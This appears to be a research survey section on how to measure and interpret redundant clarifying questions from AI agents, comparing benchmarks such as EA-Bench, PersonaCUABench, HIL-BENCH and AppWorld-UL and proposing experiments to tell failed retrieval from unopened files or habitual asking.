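Labeling starts with a record of what the agent had received when it asked: the prompt, the earlier turns, the files it had opened and the results of its tools. Files that came with the task but that the agent had not opened belong in a separate record, so that the researcher can tell a failure to open a file from a failure to use it. The easiest mistake is to save the record at the end of the episode. If an agent asks for an address and the user supplies it, the finished transcript contains the address,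 and a judge may conclude that the agent already had it when it asked. A researcher can also save too little. If the software has dropped early turns and the researcher keeps only the shortened input, a question that the user answered in one of those turns will look necessary.

Next, the researcher splits compound questions into separate requests. "Which address should I use for Grant, and do you want a gift note?" contains one redundant request and one that may be about missing information. For ten such messages, counting separate requests gives a redundancy rate of 50%. Counting whole messages gives 100% if any redundant part makes the message redundant, and 0% if any useful part makes it not redundant. This choice matters because agents often ask compound questions. Pu and colleagues flagged poor question quality in 97% of the GPT-5.2 trials that contained questions, and in 45% to 77%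 of such trials for four other models, mainly because the agents bundled several questions together.

A judge then searches the saved record for the answer to each request. It should quote the passage it relies on so that a person can check the label. A model judge can overlook a sentence in a long record, just as the agent did, and label a redundant question as necessary. It can also accept a passage that mentions the right subject but doesn't answer the question, such as Grant's address on an old order. A judge given the complete version of the task may take the answer from text that the agent never saw. CLARITI's training judge reduced that risk by trying to answer from the shortened report alone.

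The judge labels each question after searching the context for the answer, because finding the answer does not always make the question redundant. The user may have asked to be the one who approves a payment, or the recorded fact may be out of date. A scheme with only two labels, "in the context" and "not in the context", would count every requested confirmation as redundant. Confirmation questions need their own label, and the judge needs to know what the user asked to be consulted about.

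Finally, people label a sample of the questions without seeing the judge's labels. This check matters most when redundant questions are rare. Let r be the true share of redundant questions, s the share of these that the judge catches, and q the share of all other questions that it correctly leaves alone. The judge will then report

measured share = r × s + (1 − r) × (1 − q).

With r at 10% and both s and q at 90%, the judge reports 18%, and half of the questions it calls redundant are not. If the hand labels supply s and q, the researcher can work back to the true share:

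r = (measured share + q − 1) ÷ (s + q − 1).

But a random sample of 100 questions would contain only about ten redundant ones, so a single mistake by the judge would move the estimate of s by ten percentage points.

### Questions about stated requirements

Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaCUABench*, sorted 609 questions from nine models carrying out tasks in a web browser. Each of the 74 tasks had an original instruction with a list of requirements. GPT-5.6-terra simulated a user with one of 44 personas, such as a retired person or a manager working to a deadline, and rewrote the instruction in that person's words. The rewritten request could leave requirements out, describe them loosely or add new ones. The agent saw only the rewritten request and could ask up to five questions. Each model also attempted every task with the original instruction. Average completion, where 1 means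 that the agent met every requirement, was 0.689 with the original instructions and 0.441 with the rewritten ones.

The agents could have recovered some of this loss by asking about what the rewriting left out, but only 24% of their questions did so. 53% were about a requirement the user had already stated, and 23% were about no requirement on the list. The last two columns of the table give the share of rewritten requests on which the model asked any questions.

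| Model | Questions | About an omitted requirement | Asked on information tasks | Asked on action tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 158 | 15% | 23.0% | 53.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 122 | 27% | 11.8% | 49.3% |
| MiniMax M3 | 96 | 21% | 4.6% | 40.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 65 | 42% | 2.0% | 31.2% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 64 | 23% | 3.3% | 27.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 55 | 36% | 4.6% | 22.9% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 31 | 10% | 3.3% | 16.7% |
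| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9 | 33% | 0.0% | 6.4% |
| Grok 4.6 | 9 | 33% | 1.3% | 2.8% |

Many of these questions were confirmations, so the 53% is not the share that were redundant. Action tasks, such as sending an email or booking a stay, make up about four fifths of the rewritten requests on which an agent asked anything. On these tasks, agents asked questions in 78% of the runs where the user wanted to review the work first, mostly to confirm, and in 16% of the runs where the user told the agent to act. In one task, a user hiring a freelancer wanted a fixed price confirmed before the agent sent an offer. An agent that replied, "The price is $1,800; shall I send the offer?" would be asking about a stated requirement, but also doing what the user had asked. Li, Cao and colleagues do not report how many of the 609 questions were confirmations, or how many of those confirmations users had requested.

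The 53% can also include questions about requirements that the user stated only loosely. Someone who wants a flight "in July" has mentioned a travel date, but an agent that asks which day is still asking for missing information.

The share of redundant questions could also be higher than 53%, because the list contains only the requirements in the original instruction, and the simulated users often added other constraints. If an agent asked a second time about a budget limit that a user had added, the question would be redundant but would probably be counted among the 23% that concern no listed requirement.

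The labels may also ignore when the user stated a requirement. The researchers count a requirement as raised if the user mentions it anywhere in the dialogue, even in reply to the agent. If they label questions by the same rule, a question that drew out an omitted requirement would count as a question about a stated one.

Two people checked a sample of GPT-5.6-terra's other judgments, but not its question labels. The most similar judgment they checked was whether the user had raised a requirement. The two annotators agreed with the model on 88.1% and 84.7% of cases, but much of this agreement would be expected by chance. The model marked 82.6% of the requirements as raised, so anyone who nearly always answered "raised" would usually have agreed with it. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.47 for one annotator and 0.20 for the other.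 The check also covered only information tasks, whereas the agents asked most of their questions on action tasks.

### When the agent has to ask

The agents asked more often on tasks that they also tended to fail with the original instruction, so comparing runs with and without a question would not show whether asking helped. Li, Cao and colleagues therefore reran GPT-6 Astra on every task with the same opening requests, but required it to ask at least one question before it acted. Among rewritten requests, the share of runs with a question rose from 38% to 100%, and completion went from 0.434 to 0.421. Forcing the model to ask therefore had no clear effect on completion (95% confidence interval for the change, −0.042 to +0.018). The extra questions also did not bring out what users had omitted. On information tasks, the share of requirements that users mentioned at some point went from 0.757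 to 0.740.

The runs with original instructions are more relevant to redundant questions, because on action tasks those instructions were already complete and a compulsory question had no missing requirement to uncover. With a compulsory question, completion on these tasks fell from 0.583 to 0.472. Five of the 36 tasks went from pass to fail and one went from fail to pass. This is weak evidence, because if asking made no difference, a split at least this uneven among six changed results would still occur about 22% of the time.

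In all five new failures, the simulated user replied with a constraint that was not in the instruction, such as a year that differed from the website's data or a wish to confirm by message before hiring. GPT-6 Astra followed the new constraint and submitted nothing, so the checker recorded a failure.

The simulated user's prompt encourages such inventions by telling the model to answer from the original instruction where it can, and otherwise to answer as the person plausibly would. In the main experiment, 78% of the simulated user's answers added details absent from the task, and 9% conflicted with it. Runs with a conflicting answer averaged 0.14 for completion, compared with 0.29 for the others. In one case, an agent asked which year the user meant. All four personas answered 2025 or 2026, but the website held data for 2024, and all four runs failed. When given the original instruction,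 the agent asked nothing and passed.

A real customer might also add a condition when asked, but the customer would actually want it, and an agent that respected it would serve them well. The fall in completion is therefore weak evidence that unneeded questions harm real users. It is better evidence that the measured harm depends on how the experimenter writes the simulated user. In Pu and colleagues' design, the simulated user answers only questions about deleted details and otherwise leaves the decision to the agent. A redundant question in that design wastes a turn but is less likely to mislead the agent.

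### Counting trials instead of questions

Pu and colleagues come closer to labelling redundancy itself, but their "redundant" and "unnecessary" flags overlap because both cover questions about details that the prompt already states. If an agent asks two questions and one is about a deadline given in the prompt, it can receive both flags for that mistake, so adding the two rates would count the mistake twice.

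The model-by-model rates combine these flags with a third, for asking at least three questions with little benefit, in a category called over-clarification. The rates are shares of trials rather than questions. A trial is one run of an agent on a task, and the table covers only trials in which the agent asked something.

| Model | Trials with questions | Over-clarification | Over-clarification in failed trials |
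|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 280 | 38% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 167 | 22% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 188 | 15% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 153 | 12% | 15% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 132 | 8% | 16% |

GPT-5.2 stands out partly because it asked more questions. On one of the three task collections, it averaged 1.73 questions in trials where it asked any, while the other models averaged 1.05 to 1.11. A model that stops after one question can't receive the redundant flag or the excessive-cost flag. Dividing each model's rate by its average number of questions would bring GPT-5.2 (about 0.22) close to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (about 0.20), but the comparison is rough because the averages come from a single collection.

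Over-clarification was more common in failed trials, most clearly for Claude Opus 4.5. This does not show that redundant questions cause failure, because the flag for excessive cost depends on how little the answers improved the result, so failed trials are by definition more likely to receive it.

The researchers chart each flag separately for GPT-5.2. Its most frequent problems were asking compound questions and failing to ask about critical missing details, so asking about stated facts was not its main weakness.

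The researchers also warned every agent that its task might lack critical information and told it to ask for missing details. In a further test with Claude Sonnet 4.5, they varied how the prompt described the user. Over 300 trials, the model asked 266 questions when the user was described as waiting in the session to help, 186 under the original prompt, and 124 when the user was described as very busy. Access to the waiting user raised the average score for partial progress by 25.6 percentage points, and access to the busy user raised it by 16.7. An over-clarification rate measured under one prompt is therefore a poor guide to the same model's behavior under another.

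### Comparing questions with a list of gaps

A researcher can avoid searching the context by listing in advance everything the agent lacks. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) does this for 300 tasks, half software repairs and half database queries. Annotators created three to five gaps in each task by removing information, making it ambiguous or introducing a contradiction. They recorded the answer to each gap and required that it appear nowhere in the agent's materials. When the agent asks a question, the open model Llama 3.3 70B, acting as judge, compares it with the list. The agent receives the recorded answer if the question targets a listed gap, and the words "irrelevant question" otherwise. A question about something in the agent's original materials can match the list only if the judge makes a mistake.

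The study's main measure, ASK-F1, combines precision P, the share of questions that match a gap, with recall R, the share of gaps that the agent resolves by asking:

ASK-F1 = 2 × P × R ÷ (P + R).

If a task has four gaps, an agent that resolves three of them with three questions has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.75 and a score of 0.86. One redundant question lowers both the precision and the score to 0.75. Three redundant questions lower the precision to 0.50 and the score to 0.60.

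This penalty does not apply when the agent asks again about a gap that the user has already filled. The repeated question still matches the list, so the published formula counts it as relevant. Three such repeats would raise the score in the last example from 0.60 to 0.71.

In the main comparison of four models, precision ranged from 26.3% to 56.5%, so between 43.5% and 73.7% of their questions matched no gap. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 4.5 questions per database task and 4.7 per software task. Roughly two of those per database task and three and a half per software task were unmatched. The unmatched questions were not necessarily redundant. The judge also rejects questions that are too broad, and a question about an unlisted detail matches nothing even if the agent could not have found the answer.

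Compared with human labels, the judge had a precision of 97% and a recall of 91%, so it rejected about 9% of the questions that people considered relevant. At those rates, an agent with a true precision of 60% would appear to have about 56%.

Unmatched questions were also not the main reason these agents failed. GPT-5.3-Codex asked only 1.0 question per database task and resolved 14.0% of the gaps, and it asked 1.5 per software task and resolved 23.5%. Even the best result, from Claude Opus 4.6 on database tasks, left 38.8% unresolved. The score includes recall because a model could improve its precision by asking less and still become a worse assistant.

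Elfeki and colleagues also used the list to train an open model, Qwen3 32B. A question that targets a gap earns 0.3, while one that is irrelevant or repeats a resolved gap loses 0.1. At the end of the task, the model also earns a reward equal to the share of gaps it asked about. Asking about a stated detail therefore lowers the model's total reward, whereas a reward for user-answerable questions would have raised it. But the penalty is mild. In a task with four gaps, finding a new one is worth 0.55 in total, so asking raises the reward on average whenever the chance of finding one exceeds about 15%. This gives the model little incentive to search its files thoroughly before asking about a possible gap.

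The researchers trained the model on 120 tasks in each domain and tested it on 30 others. On database tasks, ASK-F1 rose from 18% to 46%, and the share of tasks that the model solved in at least one of three attempts rose from 11% to 24%. On software tasks, ASK-F1 rose from 4% to 21%, and the share solved rose from 1% to 7%. Training in one domain also improved the model in the other, though by less. Because the same judge supplied the training reward and the test score, some of the gain in ASK-F1 could come from learning what that judge accepts. The rise in solved tasks suggests that the model also obtained more useful answers, although the 13-point rise on database tasks amounts to only about four of the 30 tasks.

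Precision rose along with recall, so the trained model did not improve just by asking more questions. Redundant questions probably became a smaller share of the total, but the researchers did not sort the remaining irrelevant questions by type, so the share of irrelevant questions could have fallen because the model asked fewer vague ones instead.

### Callers who have to repeat themselves

With a voice agent, the researcher has to establish what the agent heard. Bogavelli and colleagues excuse an agent that asks again because speech recognition garbled the first answer, but how well this exception works depends on how the agent processes speech. Some agents convert speech to text and pass the text to a language model. The judge reads the same transcript as the model, so it can see when a booking code was garbled. Other agents process the sound directly and produce no such transcript, so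 the judge reads the words that the simulated caller was meant to say. If one of these agents mishears the code, the judge still sees the correct one, and a sensible request to repeat it can look redundant.

The judge gives each conversation a single progress score, which falls when the agent re-asks a question but also when it stalls or repeats itself, so the scores can't be used to calculate a separate rate of re-asking. In a later check, the judges' ratings agreed well with human linguists' ratings, with kappas between 0.777 and 0.845 on four measures. But a judge can rate whole conversations reliably and still mislabel individual questions.

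Before scoring a conversation, the study uses automated checks to test whether the simulated caller kept to its assigned goal and spoke its lines correctly. If it did not, the software runs the conversation again. Across four systems, 12.0% of trials had to be rerun. A similar check on the simulated web users in *PersonaCUABench* could have caught answers that conflicted with the original instruction before they affected the agents' scores.

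### Deployed agents

In all these studies, agents questioned simulated users, in tasks that researchers had built or adapted. None identifies which questions from deployed agents are redundant, so none gives a rate for ordinary use. Elfeki and colleagues point out that Claude Code has a tool for asking the user questions and that Codex and Cursor offer interactive modes, so developers could collect the necessary data.

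A researcher working from such logs would have no complete version of each task and so could not list the gaps in advance. The researcher could still check each question against the context, using only what the agent had received when it asked and the files that came with the task. Sorting questions by the agent's reason for stopping would not be enough, because a category such as "clarifying the request" would include a question about Grant's address whether or not the file gave it. Users' replies would help a little, since someone who writes "as I said above" is pointing out that the question was redundant, but many people would just type the address again.

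## Tests that count requests against a known minimum

Unlike someone working from an agent's logs, a researcher who builds the tasks can know in advance which facts the agent has to get from its user. The researcher can then compare the number of facts the agent requests with the minimum it needed. Wan and colleagues designed *EA-Bench*, the source of the question about Grant's address, to make this comparison.

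*EA-Bench* has 63 base tasks adapted from three earlier collections of office and app work. Each task has one version with complete information, which Wan and colleagues call the Full condition. They made other versions by removing facts, adding conflicting statements, adding distracting material, or combining these changes. Automated checks and human experts reduced 792 candidate conditions to 232, of which 63 are Full and 169 are altered. The Easy track has 33 of the base tasks, and the Hard track has the other 30, which involve databases, many files or long documents. Nine models attempted all 232 conditions, with GPT-5.5 as the simulated user.

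### Requests beyond the minimum

For each attempt, the excess is

E_i = Q − I_ref.

Q is the number of facts the agent requests from the user during the attempt. If the agent requests several facts in one message, each one counts. If it requests the same fact again in a later message, that fact counts again.

I_ref is the smallest number of facts whose true values determine the required output. Wan and colleagues find it by varying the facts and checking when the output changes. Suppose an agent must book a meeting with a customer unless a colleague has contacted her in the past two weeks, and the task omits both the date of the last contact and the length of the meeting. If a colleague called her yesterday, the agent doesn't book a meeting, so it needs only the date and I_ref is 1. If nobody has contacted her in that time, the agent needs both facts and I_ref is 2.

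In one real case, the model HY4 had to reschedule some meetings and needed to request a minimum of two facts. It requested four, an excess of two. Its second message to the user asked about the duration and the update notifications, although it already had the policy on both.

An agent can have a positive excess without asking a redundant question. In the customer example, an agent might ask for the date and the length in the same message and then learn that a colleague called yesterday. Its excess would be 1, but it could not have known beforehand that the length would not matter. Asking one question at a time would avoid the excess but might interrupt the user twice. Wan and colleagues' separate measure of tool calls favours a single message, because it allows only one call to the user however many facts are missing.

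### How misses hide excess

E_i is negative when the agent requests fewer facts than it needs. If E_i is +2 in one attempt and −2 in another, the average is zero, even though the first agent asked for two more facts than it needed and the second left two facts unconfirmed. Wan and colleagues therefore chart positive and negative gaps separately, and they separate successful attempts from failed ones. In failed attempts, all nine models requested fewer facts than they needed on average.

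Excess and missed requests can also cancel within a single attempt. If HY4 had asked only about the two policies it already had, Q and I_ref would both have been 2, so the excess would have been zero, the same as for an agent that asked for exactly the right facts. To catch this, a researcher also has to check which facts the agent obtained.

The next table gives the average number of facts requested on the Easy track. An alteration's level appears to be the number of facts that Wan and colleagues removed or put in conflict.

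| Condition | Tasks | GPT-6 Astra | Range for the other eight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 33 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Missing, level 1 | 23 | 1.0 | 0.2–0.6 |
| Missing, level 2 | 9 | 2.1 | 1.0–2.5 |
| Missing, level 3 | 13 | 3.1 | 1.0–1.9 |
| Conflict, level 1 | 23 | 1.0 | 0.3–0.7 |
| Conflict, level 2 | 10 | 2.0 | 1.0–2.0 |
| Conflict, level 3 | 6 | 3.0 | 0.6–2.3 |

GPT-6 Astra's averages nearly match the levels of missing facts, while most of the others fall well short. HY4 has the highest average at the second level, 2.5, partly because it made four requests about the meetings.

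### When nothing is missing

The Full condition is the clearest test of unneeded requests because I_ref is zero, so every requested fact is excess and there are no necessary requests to miss. On the Easy track, GPT-6 Astra averaged 0.2 requested facts per task, and the averages for the other eight models each rounded to 0.0. Kimi K3's question about Grant's address came from this condition, but one request in 33 tasks averages only 0.03.

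These averages leave out some attempts, because 78 of the study's 2,088 have incomplete records of the requested facts. The number of messages to the user covers every attempt, so it is a useful check. On the Full tasks, GPT-6 Astra and HY4 each averaged 0.1 messages, and the other seven models averaged 0.0. Over 33 tasks, a rounded average of 0.1 means two to four messages, and 0.0 means at most one. The nine models therefore sent at most 15 messages in 297 attempts, contacting the user in at most about 5% of them.

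The same check shows that counting requested facts can miss some messages. HY4 sent at least two messages on these tasks, yet its average for requested facts rounds to zero. Some of its messages may have asked for approval instead of a fact, or they may belong to the attempts with incomplete records.

Twelve other Easy conditions add distracting material but remove nothing, so their minimum should also be zero. GPT-6 Astra's question about a credit that the file described as "currently effective" came from one of these, and the model still completed the task. The distractions led to few such questions, with the other eight models again averaging 0.0.

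All nine models also averaged 0.0 questions on the Full tasks in the Hard track, but this is poor evidence that they had read their files carefully. Eight of them also averaged 0.0 questions on the altered Hard tasks, including those with missing facts, and none of the eight scored above 18 out of 100 on the Full versions.

### Correct answers without the facts

An agent can also avoid unneeded requests by guessing. Wan and colleagues call a success "grounded" if the agent had obtained the facts its answer depended on. On the altered Easy tasks, about 144 of 635 successes (22.7%) were not grounded. In some of these, the agent had not reviewed all the relevant files, so not all of them involved guessing a fact that only the user knew.

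GPT-6 Astra made the most unneeded requests on complete tasks, but 91 of its 92 successes on altered tasks were grounded. About 26% of the other eight models' successes were ungrounded. One model is too few to show that a greater readiness to ask explains both results, and GPT-6 Astra was also the most successful model overall. Still, the models with the lowest rates of unneeded requests had a larger share of ungrounded successes.

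Guessing works because some answers are more likely than others. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that a model with 30 billion parameters answered about 60% to 70% of cases correctly on MediQ, a medical test, from the incomplete opening information alone. Their own test, MT-InfoSeek, counters guessing by using several versions of each problem that start with the same information but have different answers. A model that always guesses the most likely answer will get some versions wrong.

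### Questions in a constraint problem

MT-InfoSeek has 5,251 problems in mathematics, logic, biology, medicine and general knowledge. Most consist of variables, rules that connect them, some known values and a target whose value the model must find. The target is settled when it has the same value in every combination of values that fits the rules and the known values. If it isn't settled, the minimum is the size of the smallest set of variables whose values would always settle it.

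One arithmetic problem includes these rules and this known value:

T = 3C, F3 = T − F1 − F2, F2 = 25.

The target is F3. Substituting the first rule and the known value into the second gives F3 = 3C − F1 − 25, so the model needs two more values, C and F1. Asking for F2 would be redundant, because its value is already in the problem.

The same framework can identify a redundant question whose answer the model has to infer. In one logic problem, the model is given the rule that anyone who is smart is jittery and the fact that the person is smart. It isn't told that the person is jittery, but this is true in every combination of values that fits the problem, so asking about it would be redundant. Huang and colleagues use this test to decide whether the target is settled, and a researcher could apply it to any variable the model asks about. That would give an exact context check without a model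 judge, but only for problems that can be written as explicit rules.

Except in their version of the game Twenty Questions, each question either asks about a needed variable or does not. Some questions about other variables are irrelevant but not redundant, because the agent doesn't already know the values.

The main error that Huang and colleagues report is that models ask too little. The models usually detected that a problem was incomplete, but they underestimated how many values were missing and often stopped before they had enough information. Even when told how many variables they needed, they seldom picked the right set if it contained two or more. This may help explain some redundant questions, since a model that detects a gap but can't identify what is missing could ask for a detail it already has.

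With the same total number of questions, models also usually did better when they read each answer before asking the next than when they asked everything at once. An agent that sends all its questions in one message may interrupt the user less often but choose its questions less well.

### Expected questions in *AppWorld-UL*

*AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) uses realistic tasks instead of explicit rules. Its agents work with nine simulated apps for activities such as shopping, email and music. Each of the 516 tasks comes with a list of questions the agent is expected to ask and the user's answers. Some questions fill a gap in the instructions, some report that a request is impossible, and some ask for confirmation where the user wants to be asked.

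*Interaction precision*, like the precision in *HIL-BENCH*, is the share of the agent's questions that match the list. The table gives precision for two ways of running the models. A code agent writes programs that operate the apps, while a function-calling agent uses the model's built-in tool calling.

| Model | Code agent | Function-calling agent |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 68.8% | 47.7% |
| GLM 5.1 | 66.7% | – |
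| Qwen 3.7 Max | 65.4% | 56.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65.1% | 47.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.5% | 54.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.9% | 60.1% |

Changing how the agent ran lowered Kimi K2.6's precision by 21 percentage points but left Claude Opus 4.7's almost unchanged. The rate of unneeded questions therefore depends on both the model and the software around it.

Between 31% and 52% of the questions were not on the list, but as in *HIL-BENCH*, an unlisted question is not necessarily redundant. Chen and colleagues point out that many tasks have several valid solutions, which an agent may reasonably ask about. Tasks with a missing detail or an impossible request have only one expected question each, so an agent that asks that question and one other sensible question has a precision of 50%.

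For this reason, the study's main score requires the agent to complete the task and ask every expected question, but extra questions, including redundant ones, don't lower it. Chen and colleagues also compare agents by the number of messages they send the user and by the cost in dollars per task. Agents that asked more or spent more did not reliably get better results.

Precision was 80% to 91% in successful attempts and 40% to 47% in failed ones, but this does not show that extra questions caused the failures. If a task has one expected question and the agent asks only other questions, its precision is zero, and the missing answer may have caused the failure.

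Some tasks also test whether the agent asks for unnecessary confirmation. In one, the user wants a coffee maker, and two suitable machines are cheap enough that the agent can buy one without asking. If the agent asks anyway, the simulated user tells it that it doesn't have to. The question is redundant because the instructions already allow the purchase.

### Why the rates differ

*EA-Bench* reports few requests on its Full tasks, while in *PersonaCUABench* 53% of agents' questions concerned a requirement the user had already stated. Much of this apparent conflict arises because *EA-Bench* divides by the number of tasks and *PersonaCUABench* divides by the number of questions. Every fact requested on a Full task is unneeded, so dividing by requests there would give a rate of 100%.

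The *PersonaCUABench* figure can also be converted to a rate per run. The agents asked 609 questions in 3,330 runs, and about 323 of those questions (53%) were about a stated requirement, or roughly 0.10 per run. On *EA-Bench*'s Full tasks in the Easy track, the nine models requested an average of between about 0.02 and 0.05 facts per attempt, if those records are complete. *PersonaCUABench* still has the higher rate, but the gap is much smaller than the one between 53% and zero.

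The tasks account for some of what remains. In *EA-Bench*'s Full condition, the agent has complete and consistent instructions and files, while in *PersonaCUABench* a stated requirement may be too vague for the agent to act on without asking.

The studies also differ in how they treat confirmations. If a user has asked to approve the price before an offer goes out, the agent's request for approval would probably count as a question about a stated requirement in *PersonaCUABench*. In *AppWorld-UL*, it would be an expected question and raise the agent's precision. *EA-Bench* counts requested facts, so a request for approval alone might not count.

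The users in *PersonaCUABench* often wanted to be consulted. Li, Cao and colleagues found 343 action-task runs that scored lower than the same model's run with the original instruction. In 138 of these, the agent had correctly stopped because the user had asked for a draft or a review, or wanted to take the last step themselves. Wan and colleagues' result is therefore the better guide to how often agents ask when their instructions are complete and nobody has asked to review the work.

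GPT-6 Astra asked the most questions in *PersonaCUABench* and requested the most facts on *EA-Bench*'s Full tasks. This suggests that the difference between models does not come only from one test.

### Simulated users and real people

Chen and colleagues reviewed 312 of their simulated user's replies and found only four incorrect. This is good evidence that the simulated user kept to its list of answers, but it doesn't show that people would have written the same requests or reacted the same way.

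*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on customer-service tasks for an online shop, using GPT-4o as the agent for both. Changing only the model that played the customer moved the agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%. On tasks where the agent always failed with a simulated user, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people in the United States. On tasks where it succeeded 60% of the time with a simulated user, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people.

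The effect on how often the agent asked questions was smaller. It asked one in 51.8% of its turns with simulated users and 56.3% with people. These figures cover all questions, so the increase could come from redundant questions, necessary ones or both. People may have left more for the agent to find out. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the same 165 tasks and found that the simulators gave more information at the start and pushed back less often when a conversation went wrong.

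If people say less at the start than simulated users do, the agent has more reason to ask questions and fewer stated facts to ask about again. A smaller share of its questions could then be redundant, even if it used its context no better. But an agent that misunderstands a person may ask again for something the person has already said. Seshadri and colleagues found that the agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. If misunderstandings caused part of that gap, some groups of users may also have to repeat themselves more often, and a test that simulates only one style of user would not detect this.

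These problems affect *EA-Bench*'s Full condition less than *PersonaCUABench*. Its instructions and files are fixed before the agent starts, and the simulated user replies only when the agent asks something. How well the simulated user imitates a person therefore cannot affect whether the agent makes a first unneeded request, though it can affect later ones. In *PersonaCUABench*, the simulated user writes most of the opening requests, so the way it writes them affects even the agent's first question.

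## What redundant questions show about context use

Counting redundant questions doesn't explain why an agent asked them. Kimi K3 asked for Grant's address, which was in the file, but that alone doesn't show that it failed to use its context. The file may not have been open when it asked, and agents can ask for facts they have already found.

### Three explanations

An agent may ask a redundant question because it never opened the file that contains the answer (an *unopened source*). The fact was then not in its context, so the question shows poor searching, not poor reading. In a *failed retrieval*, the fact was in the context, but the model did not use it when choosing its next step. The agent may also have *asked anyway*, although it could already have acted on the fact, perhaps because training had rewarded questions. Only a failed retrieval fully supports the conclusion that the agent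 did not use its context.

A model doesn't keep a list of the facts it has noticed, so "it had the fact" has to be defined by behaviour. Here it means that the model would have acted correctly on the fact if it had been unable to ask. Researchers can test this by preventing the agent from asking and watching what it does.

| Change | Unopened source | Failed retrieval | Asked anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
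| The user declines to answer | The agent opens the file or guesses | The agent guesses or stops | The agent continues with the right address |
| The sentence moves to another place in the text | No change, unless it moves into the prompt | The question becomes more or less frequent | No change |
| The model must answer its own question from its context, without tools | It can only guess | It often fails | It answers correctly |

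All of these tests have flaws. If the user declines by writing "it's in the file", the reply tells the agent where to look. A neutral refusal such as "I can't answer that now, please carry on" is better, but it may still prompt the agent to reread the file. Moving the sentence works only if the text is long enough for position to matter.

When a model is told to answer from its context, a correct answer shows that it can retrieve the fact when instructed to, but it may not have tried to before it asked. *Factorized Context Attention* (2026) describes a related check, in which the model reads a span of text and a question, then answers whether the text contains the information needed. The score is the log-odds of "Yes" against "No". A researcher could apply this check to the passage about Grant, but doing so would also direct the model to that passage.

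### A worked experiment

Suppose a researcher collects 100 runs in which an agent asked for an address that was in the task file. Each task has four possible addresses. The researcher checks the logs and finds that in 20 runs the agent had not opened the file before asking. The researcher then restarts each of the other 80 runs twice from the record saved when the agent asked.

In one restart, the user declines to answer, and the agent sends the parcel to the right address in 56 runs (70%). In the other, the researcher turns off the tools and tells the agent to answer its own question from the context, which it does correctly in 68 runs (85%). Some of these will be lucky guesses, so the researcher repeats both restarts with the sentence deleted, and the agent is right 25% of the time.

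If k is the share of runs in which the agent really used the sentence, then

share correct = k + (1 − k) × 0.25, so k = (share correct − 0.25) ÷ 0.75.

This gives 48 of the 80 runs (60%) when the user declined and 64 (80%) when the model had to answer from its context. The 100 questions divide as follows.

| What the agent did | Runs |
|---|---|
| Had not opened the file | 20 |
| Could not retrieve the address even when told to look | 16 |
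| Retrieved it only when told to look | 16 |
| Used it once the user declined to answer | 48 |

The numbers are invented, but the example shows why one test is not enough. Without the refusal, the researcher would know that the model could retrieve the address in 64 runs and might conclude that it had asked anyway in all of them. But in 16 of those runs, the model didn't use the address until someone told it to look.

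The 48 is a maximum for asking anyway, because the refusal may have caused some agents to reread the file. It is also imprecise, with a 95% margin of about 11 either way from 80 runs. The subtraction assumes that any agent that used the address after a refusal would also have found it when told to look. Fresh runs could test the estimate by placing the sentence at the start, middle and end of the file. If the agent had asked anyway in most cases, moving the sentence should make little difference to how often it asks.

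No published study of redundant questions appears to have run this experiment.

### Why a completed task is poor evidence

Kimi K3 and GPT-6 Astra both completed their *EA-Bench* tasks after asking redundant questions. By then, the user had supplied the fact again in a short message at the end of the context, where it is hard to miss. All three explanations predict success after that, so completing the tasks doesn't show that the models had understood the file all along.

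Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) show in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* how much repetition can help. They split complete instructions into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. In one maths problem, the user first asks how long Jay needs to make snowballs for a fight, then reveals over later turns that he makes 20 an hour, that he wants 60, and that two melt every 15 minutes. By the last turn, the context can contain everything in the original problem.

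In two other versions, the user also repeated earlier pieces, either all of them at every turn or all of them in one extra message at the end. The table gives average scores out of 100 on four kinds of task.

| How the model received the instruction | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Complete, in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| In pieces | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| In pieces, with earlier ones repeated at every turn | 61.8 | 65.3 |
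| In pieces, with a full restatement at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |

The repetitions added no information, yet scores rose by 6 to 18 points. Part of the gain from the final restatement may come from the extra attempt it gives the model, since Laban and colleagues score a conversation by its best attempt. But repeating earlier pieces at every turn adds no extra turn, and it still helped both models. A user's answer to a redundant question could help an agent in the same way, even if the agent had failed to retrieve the fact the first time.

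### Facts spread over several turns

The main experiment compared 15 models on six kinds of task in more than 200,000 simulated conversations. Average scores fell by 39% when the instruction arrived in pieces over several turns. When the models received the same pieces as a list in one message, they kept 95.1% of their original performance, so the rewording caused little of the drop. The models often failed to use facts given over several turns, even though they could use the same facts when given them together.

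The user put every piece directly into the conversation, so an unopened source can't explain this. Failed retrieval probably explains some of it. In one task, the user supplied new documents at each turn and the model had to cite them in a summary. By the eighth turn, 20% of citations went to documents from that turn, compared with 8% for documents from turns 2 and 3. Failed retrieval would produce this kind of position effect, though the effect was weaker in the better models.

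The models also scored lower when they answered early. On the coding and maths tasks, conversations in which the model first tried to answer during the first fifth of the turns scored 30.9 on average, compared with 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. Laban and colleagues think that early answers contain assumptions that the model fails to drop when the user later contradicts them. If so, the context contains both the right fact and the model's wrong guess.

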